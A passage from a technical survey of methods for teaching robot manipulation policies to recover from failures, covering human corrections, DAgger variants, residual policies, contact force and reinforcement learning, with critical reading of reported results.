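A recording of a recovery also contains the mistake that made it necessary, and a policy can learn both. Liufu and colleagues address this by training in two stages. They first cut away everything before the correction and train on what remains as a separate episode. Then they train on the complete recordings and give the policy an extra input at each step, a number between 0 and 1. Successful and corrective actions get a 1, and the actions that led into the error get a 0. In runs that never recovered, the number falls quickly towards the end, so the policy can still learn from a good approach. When the robot runs,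 this input is always 1.

In simulation, FRBench held the gripper open for about a second as the grasp began. Averaged over ten tasks, π0.5, trained only on successes, completed 15.0% of these runs, and RePO-VLA completed 37.0%. With randomised scenes, the figures were 15.4% and 43.0%.

In two of the ten tasks, opening a laptop and pressing a stapler, holding the gripper open apparently did little harm. π0.5 opened the laptop in 64% of the disturbed runs and only 52% of the normal ones. Without these two tasks, the average success rate in disturbed runs falls to 25% for RePO-VLA and 3.5% for π0.5, so π0.5 almost never recovered when the disturbance mattered. All 20 of RePO-VLA's success rates are multiples of 10%, so they may be based on fewer trials than the stated 50 per task.

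The best-known result, an increase in success under adversarial conditions from 20% to 75%, comes from two real tasks rather than this simulated test. While the robot poured water or folded a towel, a person moved an object, blocked an arm or forced something to slip. With ten trials per task, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 20 and RePO-VLA in 15. That difference is too large to be luck, but RePO-VLA needed four times the original amount of recovery data. With the original amount it succeeded in 6 trials, fewer than the 8 after the first training stage alone.

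The towel task shows how much depends on the way the policy uses the data. Each figure below should represent ten trials.

| Training data for folding a towel | Success undisturbed | Success when disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| Plus complete recordings of failures and recoveries | 0% | Not tested |
| Plus the corrections alone | 40% | 20% |
| Fourfold recovery data, without the numbers | 20% | 20% |
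| Fourfold recovery data, with the numbers | 70% | 70% |

Simply adding the complete recordings ruined the policy, presumably because it learned the mistakes too. The last two rows use the same data, so the gain between them comes from the numerical labels that distinguish good actions from bad ones. The exact labelling scheme may matter less. RECAP, the training method behind π\*0.6, also labels actions by quality, and an offline version with twice the original recovery data succeeded in 12 of 20 disturbed trials on the two tasks. RePO-VLA succeeded in 13 with the same amount of recovery data.

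### Staged failures and the policy's own

Staged failures reflect the errors their designers expected. FailSafe's data for picking up a cube contain about 23,500 failure examples, but only 189 involve a rotated gripper, so the data will hardly help a policy that usually fails by rotating the gripper. Staged errors also tend to be abrupt, whereas a policy may drift for two seconds before it misses. By then, both the arm and the object can be in positions the designers never staged.

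The experiments suggest that some of the skill carries over anyway. Lin and colleagues describe no injected errors in their tests with the three VLAs, so the failures that their model corrected were apparently the policies' own. In the RePO-VLA trials where nobody interfered with the robot, success on the two real tasks also rose from 35% to 80% with the fourfold recovery data. Better ordinary grasping could explain part of that increase, since a policy that misses less often needs to recover less often.

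All of these gains are on tasks similar to the ones people had staged failures for. None of the experiments compares staged failures with an equal number of the policy's own failures, which would show how much the difference matters. Liufu and colleagues had both kinds in simulation but don't report their effects separately.

Until someone makes that comparison, staged failures are a reasonable way to prepare a policy for errors that are easy to foresee, such as gripping too early or too late. They can't reveal a systematic error specific to the policy, such as always reaching 8 mm too far left. Someone has to catch that kind of error by watching the policy run and correcting it.

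### Contact force in the added data

None of these experiments reports contact forces, and the methods differ in how much they could teach a policy about them.

Noise injection produces real contact. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, noise that moves a position target by 2 mm against a rigid surface changes the force by 4 newtons. The operator may ease off in response, and the recording will include this correction. A policy without force input can hardly learn when to ease off. The noise can also damage fragile parts, so it should be weaker in the direction that presses into the surface.

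PARS only changes numbers in a recording, so it involves no contact. This can be harmful near a tight fit. If a peg is 10 mm inside a hole at a recorded step and PARS shifts the arm's recorded position 3 cm to the side, the peg would be inside solid material. The policy then learns to return to the hole within ten steps, but the training doesn't teach it to lift the peg first. A real peg that is 3 cm off would be resting on the surface, and the learned motion might drag it across under load. Park and Lee checked the speed and acceleration of the corrective motions, but these don't show whether the arm would press on anything. An engineer can avoid the problem by not altering recorded steps that involve contact.

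FailSafe takes its corrective poses from a part of the motion chosen to keep the gripper from colliding with the object. Its final check tests only whether the task succeeds, so a correction that presses the cube hard against the table could still pass. A force limit would be simple to add to the replay, but peak forces in a rigid-body simulator are unreliable.

The teleoperated recoveries for RePO-VLA are the best source of realistic contact, because a person controlled real arms to produce them. But every corrective action gets a score of 1, no matter how hard the arm pressed. Brouwer and colleagues stopped a demonstration when the force exceeded a limit. Applying the same rule to recoveries would keep rough corrections out of the data, though the policy could still press too hard in states the recoveries don't cover.

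## Collecting human corrections while the policy runs

Watching a policy run reveals errors that nobody would have thought to stage, such as always reaching 8 mm too far left. The person watching can take control when this happens and show the robot what to do next. One round of noisy demonstrations may make these corrections unnecessary for small errors in smooth motion, but it won't reproduce the slips and jams that a particular policy causes.

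### DAgger and its bound

Most ways of collecting such corrections descend from DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues published in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In early rounds, the expert may control a random share of the steps.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
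4. Add the answers to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the combined data and go back to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation runs.

If *u* is again the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, then for large enough N at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

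where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. Doubling the length of the task doubles the main term, whereas it quadruples the T²ε bound for plain cloning.

The proof uses a property called no regret, which holds for retraining on all the data when the loss is suitable. This means that, averaged over the rounds, the policies do almost as well in the states they reach as the best single policy chosen in hindsight would have done there. At least one of them must therefore have a low error in the states it reaches, and its extra cost is at most *u* times T times that error.

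The improvement depends on *u* being small, which is the recoverability condition. If one wrong action can knock the cup off the table, *u* can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again, regardless of how much correction data is collected.

The bound is also useful only if ε_N is small, which requires a policy that can reproduce the expert's answers. If the expert can feel that a plug has jammed but the image looks the same as when the plug is seated, no policy that receives only the image can match the expert in both cases.

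The required number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to *u*T. For *u* = 10 and T = 300, *u*T is 3,000, though the theorem omits constants and logarithmic factors. The robot projects below ran far fewer rounds, and several collected corrections only once. The theorem still gives them good reason to collect data in the states the policy visits, but it doesn't guarantee their results.

### From labels to takeovers

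Step 3 is easy for a computer program but hard for a human expert. Twenty ten-second episodes at 30 actions a second contain 6,000 states. Taking five seconds to label each one, an operator would need more than eight hours.

The answers would probably also be poor, because people steer by watching how the robot responds. Someone looking at a still image can say "further left" but can hardly say how many millimetres the robot should move in the next thirtieth of a second. If the policy predicts chunks of actions, the operator would have to specify dozens of future actions for each answer without seeing their effects.

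HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues proposed in 2019, collects interventions from the operator instead of answers about what the policy should have done. The operator watches the policy run, takes control when it gets into trouble, and steers the robot as in an ordinary demonstration. The operator's recorded actions become training data, and the team retrains the policy after each round.

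Collecting corrections through operator takeovers loses part of DAgger's guarantee. After a takeover, the operator determines which states the robot reaches, so the recording shows the right actions along the operator's path. The policy's wrong actions just before the takeover get no corrected label, although the error began there.

Correction data are still more useful than the same amount of ordinary demonstration. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with a VLA trained on 20 hours of teleoperation of two robot arms with multi-fingered hands. They then added either one hour of new demonstrations or one hour of runs with corrections. The new demonstrations brought only small, inconsistent gains on three long tasks. The policies trained on corrections scored 19% higher on average than those trained on demonstrations. Each score comes from only ten runs per task,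 so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### When to take over

An operator who takes over early records small corrections. If the gripper is 8 mm off from a cup and the operator nudges it back before it closes, the grasp succeeds, and the recording never shows the gripper closed and empty. A policy trained on such corrections misses less often but doesn't learn what to do after a miss. An operator who waits for the miss records the empty gripper, but the cup may roll out of reach.

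It makes sense to prevent failures that would break something or end the episode, and to let harmless ones happen. Instructions usually encourage operators to take over early. Hu and colleagues ask operators to step in when failure appears imminent, though the operators also correct failures that have already happened, such as a spatula missing a burger. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) also trigger corrections just before a failure.

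Having a person watch each robot all day is expensive, so *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a model called Task Sentinel that lets one person supervise several robots. The model predicts from the camera image whether the current step is complete. If the step isn't complete within a set time, the robot stops and waits for a person. To train the model, annotators marked the start and end of each step, and the last second of every successful step counted as "complete".

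Wang and colleagues detect completed steps rather than failures, because the kinds of failure change as the policy improves, while a completed step always looks much the same. This is sensible when the failure is a dropped slice of ham, but it is too slow for a robot that presses on a table, because the force can keep rising until the time runs out. Such a robot also needs a force limit.

*Genie Centurion* also provides some evidence on whether a policy learns more from its own failures than from disturbances people think up. Wang and colleagues compared corrections with ordinary demonstrations and with adversarial ones, in which someone deliberately disturbs the task during recording. These are the scores after 60 recordings per task, with 1 for complete success and partial credit for partial completion.

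| Task | Ordinary demonstrations | Adversarial demonstrations | Corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembling a sandwich | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Inserting a connector | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Heating food in a microwave | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Typing | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

The paper's task scores average 0.34, 0.55 and 0.84, although the reported averages for the first two are 0.26 and 0.48. Corrections did best on every task, but on connector insertion, where contact matters most, their lead over adversarial demonstrations is within the reported uncertainty. A disturbance also may not cause a failure, so this still doesn't compare staged failures with the policy's own failures.

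### Pushing forward or going back first

Once in control, the operator can complete the step from wherever the robot is (correction), or bring the robot back to a familiar state (recovery) and start the step again. Operators who are not told which to do mostly choose correction. In a simulated assembly task, Hu and colleagues found three to ten correction frames for every recovery frame in ordinary intervention data, and the share of recovery frames fell sharply in later rounds.

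Their method, RaC, standardises interventions with two rules:

- Every intervention begins with a recovery segment, which returns the robot to a familiar state, and continues with a correction segment, which completes the current sub-task.
- The episode ends as soon as the intervention is over.

With the first rule in force, the ratio of recovery to correction frames stayed between 1:1 and 1:2.

Hu and colleagues argue that going back is often easier to learn than going forward, even though it undoes progress. For example, a robot can start putting a hanger into a collar from many positions, but the hanger is correctly inside the collar in very few, so retreating requires less precision than inserting.

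A small calculation shows what this can be worth. Suppose an attempt from a familiar state succeeds half the time, and after a failure the robot gets back to a familiar state 90% of the time. If attempts are independent and the robot may repeat them without limit, it eventually succeeds with probability

$$\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.91$$

To match this, a policy that always pushes forward and gets one try from the failed state would have to succeed on 82% of those tries, but it succeeds only 50% of the time from a good starting position. The advantage disappears if the robot repeats the same miss each time, as some policies do.

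Genie Centurion also moves the robot back before the correction, but software does this instead of the operator. The robot keeps a record of its last three seconds, and the operator presses a button to return it to an earlier point before demonstrating the step. The button moves only the robot, so a cup that tipped over in those three seconds stays on its side. Training uses only the segments in which the operator has control, so the policy is trained on good attempts from familiar positions but not on the way back. In RaC, the operator steers the robot back, and the policy learns this motion too. An engineer who wants a robot to retreat by itself should therefore record the operator steering it back.

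### RaC's results

Hu and colleagues used two seven-joint arms and three cameras. The operator held a virtual-reality controller and pressed a side button to take over. The arm then followed the controller's movement, and releasing the button gave control back to the policy. The policy was a flow-matching network with about 300 million parameters that predicted one second of motion and executed half of it.

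The tasks on the real arms were hanging a shirt, sealing a container by snapping down four tabs on its lid, and packing a burger into a takeout box. Hanging the shirt takes five sub-tasks, from lifting the hanger off the rack to putting it back with the shirt on it. After six rounds and five hours of data, the policy completed the whole task in 78.3% of 60 trials.

| System | Data for hanging a shirt | Success rate |
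| --- | --- | --- |
| ALOHA Unleashed | About 89 hours of demonstrations | 75.0% |
| GR-3 | 116 hours of demonstrations, plus vision-language data | About 63.6% |
| RaC | 5 hours of demonstrations, recoveries and corrections | 78.3% |

With 60 trials, the 95% interval for RaC's success rate runs from about 66% to 87%, so the table doesn't show that RaC is more reliable than ALOHA Unleashed. RaC's claimed advantage is that it needs less data, and even that comparison is rough because the robots, shirts and starting positions differed between laboratories. Hu and colleagues report that, on their own robot, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations. This gain is smaller than the table suggests, but the comparison is fairer. The five hours also count only training data, not the time someone spends watching the robot between interventions.

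RaC consistently did better than HG-DAgger with the same amount of human-collected data. HG-DAgger did better than training on full demonstrations, as it had in earlier work, so Hu and colleagues don't seem to have compared RaC against a weakened version of it.

### Whether the extra retries cause the success

Hu and colleagues also report "test-time scaling", by analogy with language models that do better when they reason for longer. For each training round, they compared the policy's success rate with the average number of recoveries in the runs that completed the whole task. The two rose together, roughly in a straight line.

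This doesn't show that the extra recoveries caused the extra success, because each point represents a different policy. A policy from a later round was trained on more data of every kind, including more correct insertions, so its success rate and its number of recoveries could both rise even if the recoveries contributed little. Counting only successful runs also leaves out those in which the robot retried repeatedly and still failed.

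To measure the effect of retries, an engineer should keep the policy fixed. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs succeed without a recovery, 12 more succeed after one, and 4 more after two. If the robot had to stop at its first recovery, it would succeed in 60 runs instead of 76. Retries therefore raise the success rate by up to 16 percentage points, or somewhat less if some of those 16 runs could have succeeded without a recovery had the robot kept going.

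### Which frames to keep

When a person intervenes during a run, the recording also includes the policy's actions before the takeover, at least some of which led to the problem. A policy trained on these actions can learn to repeat the error before correcting it, which probably explains the collapse in RePO-VLA's towel-folding test.

The methods deal with this in different ways.

| Method | After the takeover | Frames kept from a run with an intervention |
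| --- | --- | --- |
| RaC | Operator goes back, completes the sub-task, and the episode ends | The operator's |
| Genie Centurion | Operator rewinds if necessary, corrects, and the policy resumes | The operator's |
| DexHiL | The run continues to the end of the task, with further takeovers if needed | Everything from the last takeover onwards |
| HandITL, the method in *Hand-in-the-Loop* | Operator corrects, and the policy resumes | The paper describes both the operator's segments and the whole run |

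RaC also keeps complete runs that succeeded without any help.

Han and colleagues discard everything before the last takeover because those actions can be wrong and inconsistent with each other. But if the operator corrects a missed grasp and later a bad release, this filter also deletes the first correction, which is good data. Marking the start and end of each takeover would let an engineer remove the policy's errors and keep both corrections.

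Even well-chosen corrections can drown in the rest of the data. In DexHiL, a correction took about three seconds to record and a full demonstration about ten. Han and colleagues therefore give each frame the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{desired share of its category}}{\text{actual share of its category}}$$

and set the desired share of interventions to one half. If interventions make up 5% of the frames, each of these counts ten times and every other frame counts about half.

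They tested this with an arm and a multi-fingered hand, in 20 trials per task after three rounds:

| Training data | Pulling out a tissue | Grasping a plush toy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary demonstrations | 15 | 7 |
| Interventions without weighting | 16 | 4 |
| Interventions with weighting | 19 | 13 |

The tissue results are too close to show a difference, but the gap between 13 and 4 successes with the toy is unlikely to be due to chance. With the toy, the unweighted corrections did no better than extra demonstrations.

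The training loss also rose at the start of each round, when the new corrections were added. This suggests a quick check before retraining, which is to compute the current policy's loss on the new corrections. If the loss is no higher than on the old demonstrations, the policy would already have done roughly what the operator did, and the takeovers may have been unnecessary.

### When to end the episode

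RaC's second rule ends the episode after one intervention, even if most of the task remains. Otherwise the robot would start the next sub-task from a state the operator had helped produce. A person probably places a shirt on a hanger more neatly than the policy does, so corrections recorded after that point may not fit the situations the policy will face alone. In the simulated assembly task, success rose faster as data was added when episodes ended early, even without the recover-first rule.

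A drawback of the rule is that the later parts of a task get few corrections at first. If a task has five sub-tasks and the policy completes each without help 80% of the time, it reaches the fifth in only 41% of episodes. At 95% per sub-task, it gets there 81% of the time. Corrections therefore roughly start with the early sub-tasks and move to later ones as the policy improves. The rule also requires more resets, which can take longer than the corrections if, for example, someone has to put a burger back on a table.

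Letting the episode continue is reasonable if the sub-tasks hardly affect each other. In a typing task, for example, typing the next letter doesn't depend much on whether the human or the policy typed the last one.

### Retraining the policy or adding a residual

Researchers can use the corrections to train the whole policy or to train a residual policy, a small network whose output is added to the existing policy's action. Experiments have given conflicting results on which works better.

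In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), the operator gently pushes the arm while the policy keeps running. The arm yields to the push, and the system records the difference between where the policy would have moved the arm and where the operator moved it. A residual policy learns these differences and also receives force readings. On flipping a book and assembling a belt, the method raised the base policy's success rate by over 60% and did better than retraining from scratch or fine-tuning.

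*ReDex* (Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. It started with a policy trained in simulation to turn objects over with a five-fingered hand. When a finger went wrong on the real hand, the operator made that finger soft and moved it while the policy controlled the others. A new policy trained with these corrections turned over a block in 20 of 25 trials, compared with 4 for the original policy. With the same corrections, a residual that switched on only when needed succeeded in 3 trials, and one that was always on succeeded in 1.

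Li and colleagues caution that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the residuals corrected one step at a time while the new policy predicted chunks of 16. But two of their observations help explain the gap. The switch rarely turned on, and the permanent residual either disturbed good motions or was too weak to cancel bad ones. If the base policy commands a finger to open at the wrong moment, a residual has to command an equally large motion in the opposite direction.

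This may also explain why residuals did well in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, where the corrections were gentle pushes and the base policy's command was probably still nearly right. A residual works well when the policy presses a plug slightly too hard on one side. Retraining is the better choice when the policy carries an empty gripper to the shelf, because a residual would have to cancel the whole transport motion and add a new approach to the object.

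He, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FAWAM*, tested a residual network on four tasks with sustained contact, such as erasing a whiteboard and peeling a cucumber. Their base policy plans actions once a second and predicts the forces the wrist sensor should measure. The residual network compares predicted with measured force ten times a second, and adjusts the planned actions when its score for whether a correction is needed exceeds 0.8.

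A force-guided residual trained on 20 episodes of human corrections per task raised the number of successes from 59 to 68 out of 80 trials. The gain was much larger when someone tilted the board or moved the object during the run, from 3 to 16 successes out of 20 trials. He et al. didn't retrain the base policy on the same corrections, so the results show that the residual can work, but not that it beats retraining.

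FAWAM trains such a switch on frames labelled "correct" if the operator intervened and "leave alone" if not. If the operator takes half a second to react, at ten frames per second, five frames in which the force was already wrong are labelled "leave alone". Training on these frames teaches the switch to stay off just as a problem begins. An engineer can avoid this by dropping the last second of data before each takeover.

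Retraining can make the policy lose skills it had before. Li and colleagues guarded against this in HandITL by mixing corrections with the original demonstrations at a ratio of 1 to 2.

### Jerks at the handover

When an operator takes over, the robot switches from the policy's commands to the operator's. If the robot hand is holding a drill and the operator's hand is open, copying the operator's pose makes the robot drop the drill. HandITL avoids this by copying only how the operator's fingers move after the takeover, so the robot hand stays still until the operator's fingers move.

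Li and colleagues found that the relative method reduced the jump in the hand command at takeover by 99.8% in a bread-clip task and by about 99% in a drill task, compared with switching directly to the operator's pose. Direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger, while the relative method kept the grasp in nearly all trials.

A smooth handover doesn't guarantee good control afterwards. In a separate test, operators controlled the robot from the start and had to pick up and place small parts. Over ten trials, they needed eight retries with direct teleoperation, one with HandITL, and 14 with a simpler relative method that also produced small jumps at handover. The paper reports the drop from eight to one as an 87.5% reduction in grasp failures. Operators pulled the drill's trigger successfully in 8 of 10 trials with HandITL and 10 of 10 with direct teleoperation.

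If the robot is pressing on something, a takeover can also change the force abruptly. Starting the operator's control from the arm's measured position removes the offset between target and measured position that produces the force. This helps when the robot is jamming a plug, but is a problem when it is holding a box against a wall. FAWAM keeps the force continuous by having the operator steer with a second arm, which follows the policy's commanded position until the takeover, so the operator starts from the same target.

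Jumps can remain in the data even if the robot moved smoothly. After recording, Li and colleagues blended the operator's finger motions into the base policy's commands in the ReDex training data. Without this blending, the new policy sometimes moved the fingers abruptly at the joins, and success on the block fell from 9 to 6 out of 10 trials. The difference could be chance, but the abrupt motions are consistent with jumps in the data causing it.

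People who take over from the policy in a hurry make hasty movements, which Li and colleagues call "panic-induced noise" in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. A policy trained on their corrections learns these movements too. Deleting the first few frames after a takeover may help, but it also discards the fastest reactions.

### What the operator's force teaches

When an operator moves a robot finger by hand, the joint sensors record where the finger was but not how hard it pressed. A policy that later commands exactly those positions will touch the object with almost no force, because the controller only pushes when the target lies beyond the actual position. ReDex therefore moves the target:

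$$\text{target} = \text{measured position} + \frac{\text{measured force}}{\text{stiffness}}$$

If a fingertip presses with 3 newtons and the stiffness is 600 newtons per metre, the training target lies 5 mm inside the object. (The actual calculation converts the force into joint torques and uses a stiffness for each joint.) Without this shift, success on the block fell from 9 to 7 out of 10, and the thumb sometimes let go too early.

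The same rule applies to teleoperated arms. The operator's commanded positions include the offset that produced the force, and recording only the measured positions loses that offset.

A policy that receives force readings can learn from this force to press harder when a grip loosens. Without those readings, it can only copy how hard operators pressed in situations that looked similar, even if they pressed too hard. In the ReDex tests, a policy trained only on finger motions succeeded in 4 of 10 trials and often stalled halfway through the turn. Adding only the force readings raised this to 6 of 10, and the policy adjusted its thumb as the contact changed.

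Operators can't regulate a force they don't feel. In FAWAM, motors in the second arm reproduce the contact forces, so the operator notices when the robot presses too hard. The HandITL operators couldn't feel what the robot touched, and they sometimes needed a moment to work the trigger precisely. An operator without touch feedback may press until the image shows the desired result, and the policy will learn that habit as the correct response to a failure.

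Recordings can teach a policy most about limiting force just after the operator takes over from a robot that is pressing too hard, when they can show the arm backing off and the force falling. RaC's recover-first rule should produce many such moments. It is still unknown whether the resulting policies press less hard, because Hu and colleagues measured success and progress rather than force. The main results of ReDex and FAWAM are also based on completed tasks.

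### Policies that retry more often

Robots attempt recoveries more often when they are taught them. In the simulated assembly task, RaC's successful runs were the longest on average, followed by HG-DAgger's, because they included more recoveries.

A policy that retries more often makes more contact after failures. Suppose a cup slips in 2% of runs, and training teaches a policy that never retried to make up to three retries, each with a 60% chance of success. It will then make about 31 retries per 1,000 runs. If 5% of retries exceed the force limit, that adds one or two violations per 1,000 runs where there were none before, even though the success rate has gone up.

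A policy can also learn to abandon attempts too early. Operators who step in when failure looks imminent will sometimes interrupt attempts that would have worked, and a policy trained on those corrections may back away from good grasps. An engineer can check for this by counting the recoveries in the logs that begin while the object is still held securely.

These recoveries are easier to vet than untrained ones because a person demonstrated them. A team can watch the recordings, measure the speeds and forces, and delete any recoveries it doesn't want the robot to copy.

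## Improving recoveries by reinforcement learning

People can correct only the mistakes they notice in time, and the robot learns only the motions they show it. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead tries actions after its own failures, and the training program scores those actions by their results. If the gripper happens to reopen after a missed grasp and the run then succeeds, training can make that motion more likely, although nobody demonstrated it.

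Physical Intelligence points out that copying the practice runs would also copy the mistakes in them. The training program has to work out which actions helped, a problem called credit assignment. For instance, a robot may pick up a portafilter (the handled basket for ground coffee) at the wrong angle and only struggle later, when fitting it into the espresso machine, so the program has to identify the grasp as the mistake.

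### Values and advantages

RECAP, the training method behind π\*0.6, gives a reward of −1 for every step, with a large penalty if the attempt ends in failure and no further penalty if it ends in success. A value function V predicts the total remaining reward from a given state. If success is certain, the value is minus the number of steps left, and any risk of failure lowers it further.

The advantage compares what happened over the next N steps with what the value function predicted at the start:

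$$A = \underbrace{r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1}}_{\text{rewards received}} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

With made-up values for the cup example and N = 50, this gives:

| What the robot does in 50 steps | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasps the cup as expected | −200 | −150 | 0 |
| Misses the cup and knocks it over | −200 | −400 | −250 |
| Backs off and starts a regrasp | −400 | −250 | +100 |
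| Carries the empty gripper to the shelf | −400 | −700 | −350 |

The regrasp gets a positive score even though the run will take longer than a clean one, because the comparison starts from the state after the miss. Persisting from that state gets a negative score.

Reinforcement learning can improve regrasping only if the policy sometimes tries it. If the policy misses in 10% of 300 practice runs and reopens its gripper after 2% of those misses, the expected number of regrasps to learn from is 0.6. Physical Intelligence lists this as a limitation of RECAP, which relies on the policy's own randomness and on human interventions to find new behaviour.

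### RECAP and π\*0.6

RECAP starts from a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned on demonstrations of one task. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy on the robot. People mark each episode as a success or a failure, and in some episodes an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. Train the value function on all the data for the task, including the failures.
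3. Calculate the advantage of each recorded action chunk, and label the chunk "positive" if the advantage is above a threshold for the task and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive.
4. Retrain the policy on all the data, with the label as an extra text input.

The label works like RePO-VLA's numbers for good and bad actions. When the robot runs, the label is always "positive" and the value function isn't needed, so the robot reacts as quickly as before. In every round, both networks restart from their pretrained versions, which Physical Intelligence found useful for avoiding drift over several rounds.

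Marking every correction as positive is a practical shortcut, but operators and takeovers are imperfect. Physical Intelligence acknowledges this and recommends corrections mainly for large mistakes.

The company tested RECAP on a two-armed robot that made espresso drinks, assembled cardboard boxes and folded laundry. Compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, adding the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and the most varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

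For box assembly, each of the two rounds used 600 autonomous runs and 360 runs with interventions. Successes per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second, so one disappointing round is not a good reason to stop. Most remaining failures were runs that exceeded the time limit.

The T-shirt tests are more informative about practice without human help. Over two rounds of 300 autonomous runs each, successes per hour rose by 50%. In a separate test, the shirt started in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly, and the collar had to end up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 autonomous runs, during which nobody demonstrated how to fix the error, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

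It's less clear whether practice taught the robot to recover. A policy can reach 97% success by making the mistake less often, by repairing it afterwards, or both, and Physical Intelligence reports only success rates and successes per hour. The time penalty also favours avoiding mistakes, since a run with a regrasp takes longer. An engineer could separate the two effects by starting the old and new policies from the same failed state and comparing how often each one finishes the task.

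### Separate scores for success and speed

RECAP's value combines the chance of success with the time needed. HABC, the method in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), instead trains one estimate of the probability *p* that the policy will still succeed and another of the number of steps left if it does. Failed runs can train only the first estimate, because they have no number of steps to success.

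Each estimate produces its own advantage, A_success or A_speed, and HABC combines them into a weight for each action in successful practice runs:

$$w = 1 + \tanh\big((1-p)\,A_{\text{success}} + p\,A_{\text{speed}}\big)$$

The weight lies between 0 and 2. When success is doubtful, it depends mostly on A_success, the change in the log-odds of success after the action. If the probability of success, *p*, is 0.2 after a missed grasp and the next action raises it to 0.6, A_success is 1.79, and the action gets a weight of about 1.9 if its speed was average. When success is likely, speed matters more. At *p* = 0.9, a regrasp that wastes a step and leaves the odds unchanged gets a weight of about 0.3.

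Actions from failed runs get a weight of zero, so the policy never trains on them, whereas RECAP trains on them with a negative label.

HABC also handles interventions differently. Fang and colleagues apply the final outcome only to the part of the run after the last takeover, to avoid rewarding the mistakes that made an operator step in. They still use the operator's actions as demonstrations.

They tested HABC with π0.5 on three two-armed tasks, with 50 trials per result:

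| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, first rounds | HABC, best version after further rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a marker in a pencil pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Open a paper bag and insert a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Fill a snack bag and pull the drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The middle column compares the methods fairly, because every competing method had the same amount of practice. HABC did best on all three tasks, though its lead of 22% to 12% could be due to chance. The last column shows what more practice can achieve, but its results are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best version. One competing method used an advantage threshold like RECAP's but left out the label that the policy receives as input, so the results don't show that HABC is better than RECAP.

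Another comparison policy was trained on equal parts demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own runs. On the pencil pouch and snack bag tasks, it did worse than a policy trained on demonstrations alone. Fang and colleagues attribute this to too much weight on the states where people intervened. Giving corrections half the total weight helped in DexHiL but not on these two tasks, so it isn't a safe default.

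Example runs show the HABC policy correcting a missed grasp or a dropped object where the original policy repeated the failed action or got stuck, but there is no count of such recoveries. Operators took over in about half of the failed practice runs, so they may have demonstrated the same corrections.

### A separate policy for each kind of failure

Practice on a real robot is slow, and someone has to reset the scene. *ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) moves the practice into simulation, as FoRe does for failed grasps. A vision-language model lists the kinds of failure found in failed simulated runs, such as a dropped can or a toolbox lid left open. ReCoVLA then trains a residual policy for each kind, leaving the VLA unchanged. On the real robot, the vision-language model identifies the failure from camera images and switches on the matching residual policy.

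The reward gives points for progress, such as moving the gripper closer to the object, grasping it, or moving the object closer to its target. If all of these counted from the start, a residual could earn points by pushing a can towards the bin without grasping it. ReCoVLA therefore gives points for placing an object only after the robot has grasped it.

Over 60 simulated trials on three tasks, the VLA alone succeeded 36.7% of the time. A residual trained on every reward term for the task raised this to 40.0%, and using only the terms relevant to the failure raised it to 48.3%. Adding conditions on when each term counts raised it to 66.7%. On the real robot, without further training, success rose from 26.7% to 61.7%. Each task had only 20 trials, but the results suggest that reinforcement learning helps much less when the reward can be earned in the wrong order.

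The list is also the method's main weakness. The vision-language model identified the right failure in 84.6% of 117 cases on the real robot, but every case was one of the ten kinds on the list. If it recognises no listed failure, no residual switches on and the VLA continues without help. When Hu and colleagues replaced some objects with unfamiliar ones, success rose from 10.0% for the VLA alone to 53.3% with recovery. This result is encouraging for new objects but provides little evidence of how the method would handle new kinds of failure.

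The images in the model's recent history are also 15 seconds apart. That may be often enough to find a can on the floor, but a jammed gripper can build up a large force in much less time.

### Learning between one attempt and the next

A value function can improve retries without changing the policy. In *To Err is Robotic*, Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) trained one on ordinary demonstrations to estimate progress from camera images. Their method, Bellman-Guided Retrials, checks whether the robot has made about a second's worth of progress in the last second. If it has clearly made less, the robot stops, pulls its arm back and tries again.

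For the next attempt, the policy proposes several action chunks, and the robot executes the one that stays furthest from the arm positions where earlier attempts went wrong. In one simulated task, an invisible barrier blocked some parts of a shower caddy, and without this selection the robot often kept trying the blocked parts.

The method raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and 50 on a real arm that lifted toy kitchen objects. Triggering retreats at fixed intervals helped less, so their timing contributed to the gain. But an engineer has to supply the retreat, and the robot can only choose among approaches the policy already produces.

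*FAR* goes further and changes the policy between attempts. After a failure, the arm returns to its starting pose and the objects stay where they are. The method then works in four steps:

1. Find the action chunks during which the estimated value fell most.
2. For each of these, sample alternatives from the policy and keep those that differ moderately from the failed chunk. A very similar chunk would probably fail again, and a very different one may be unreliable.
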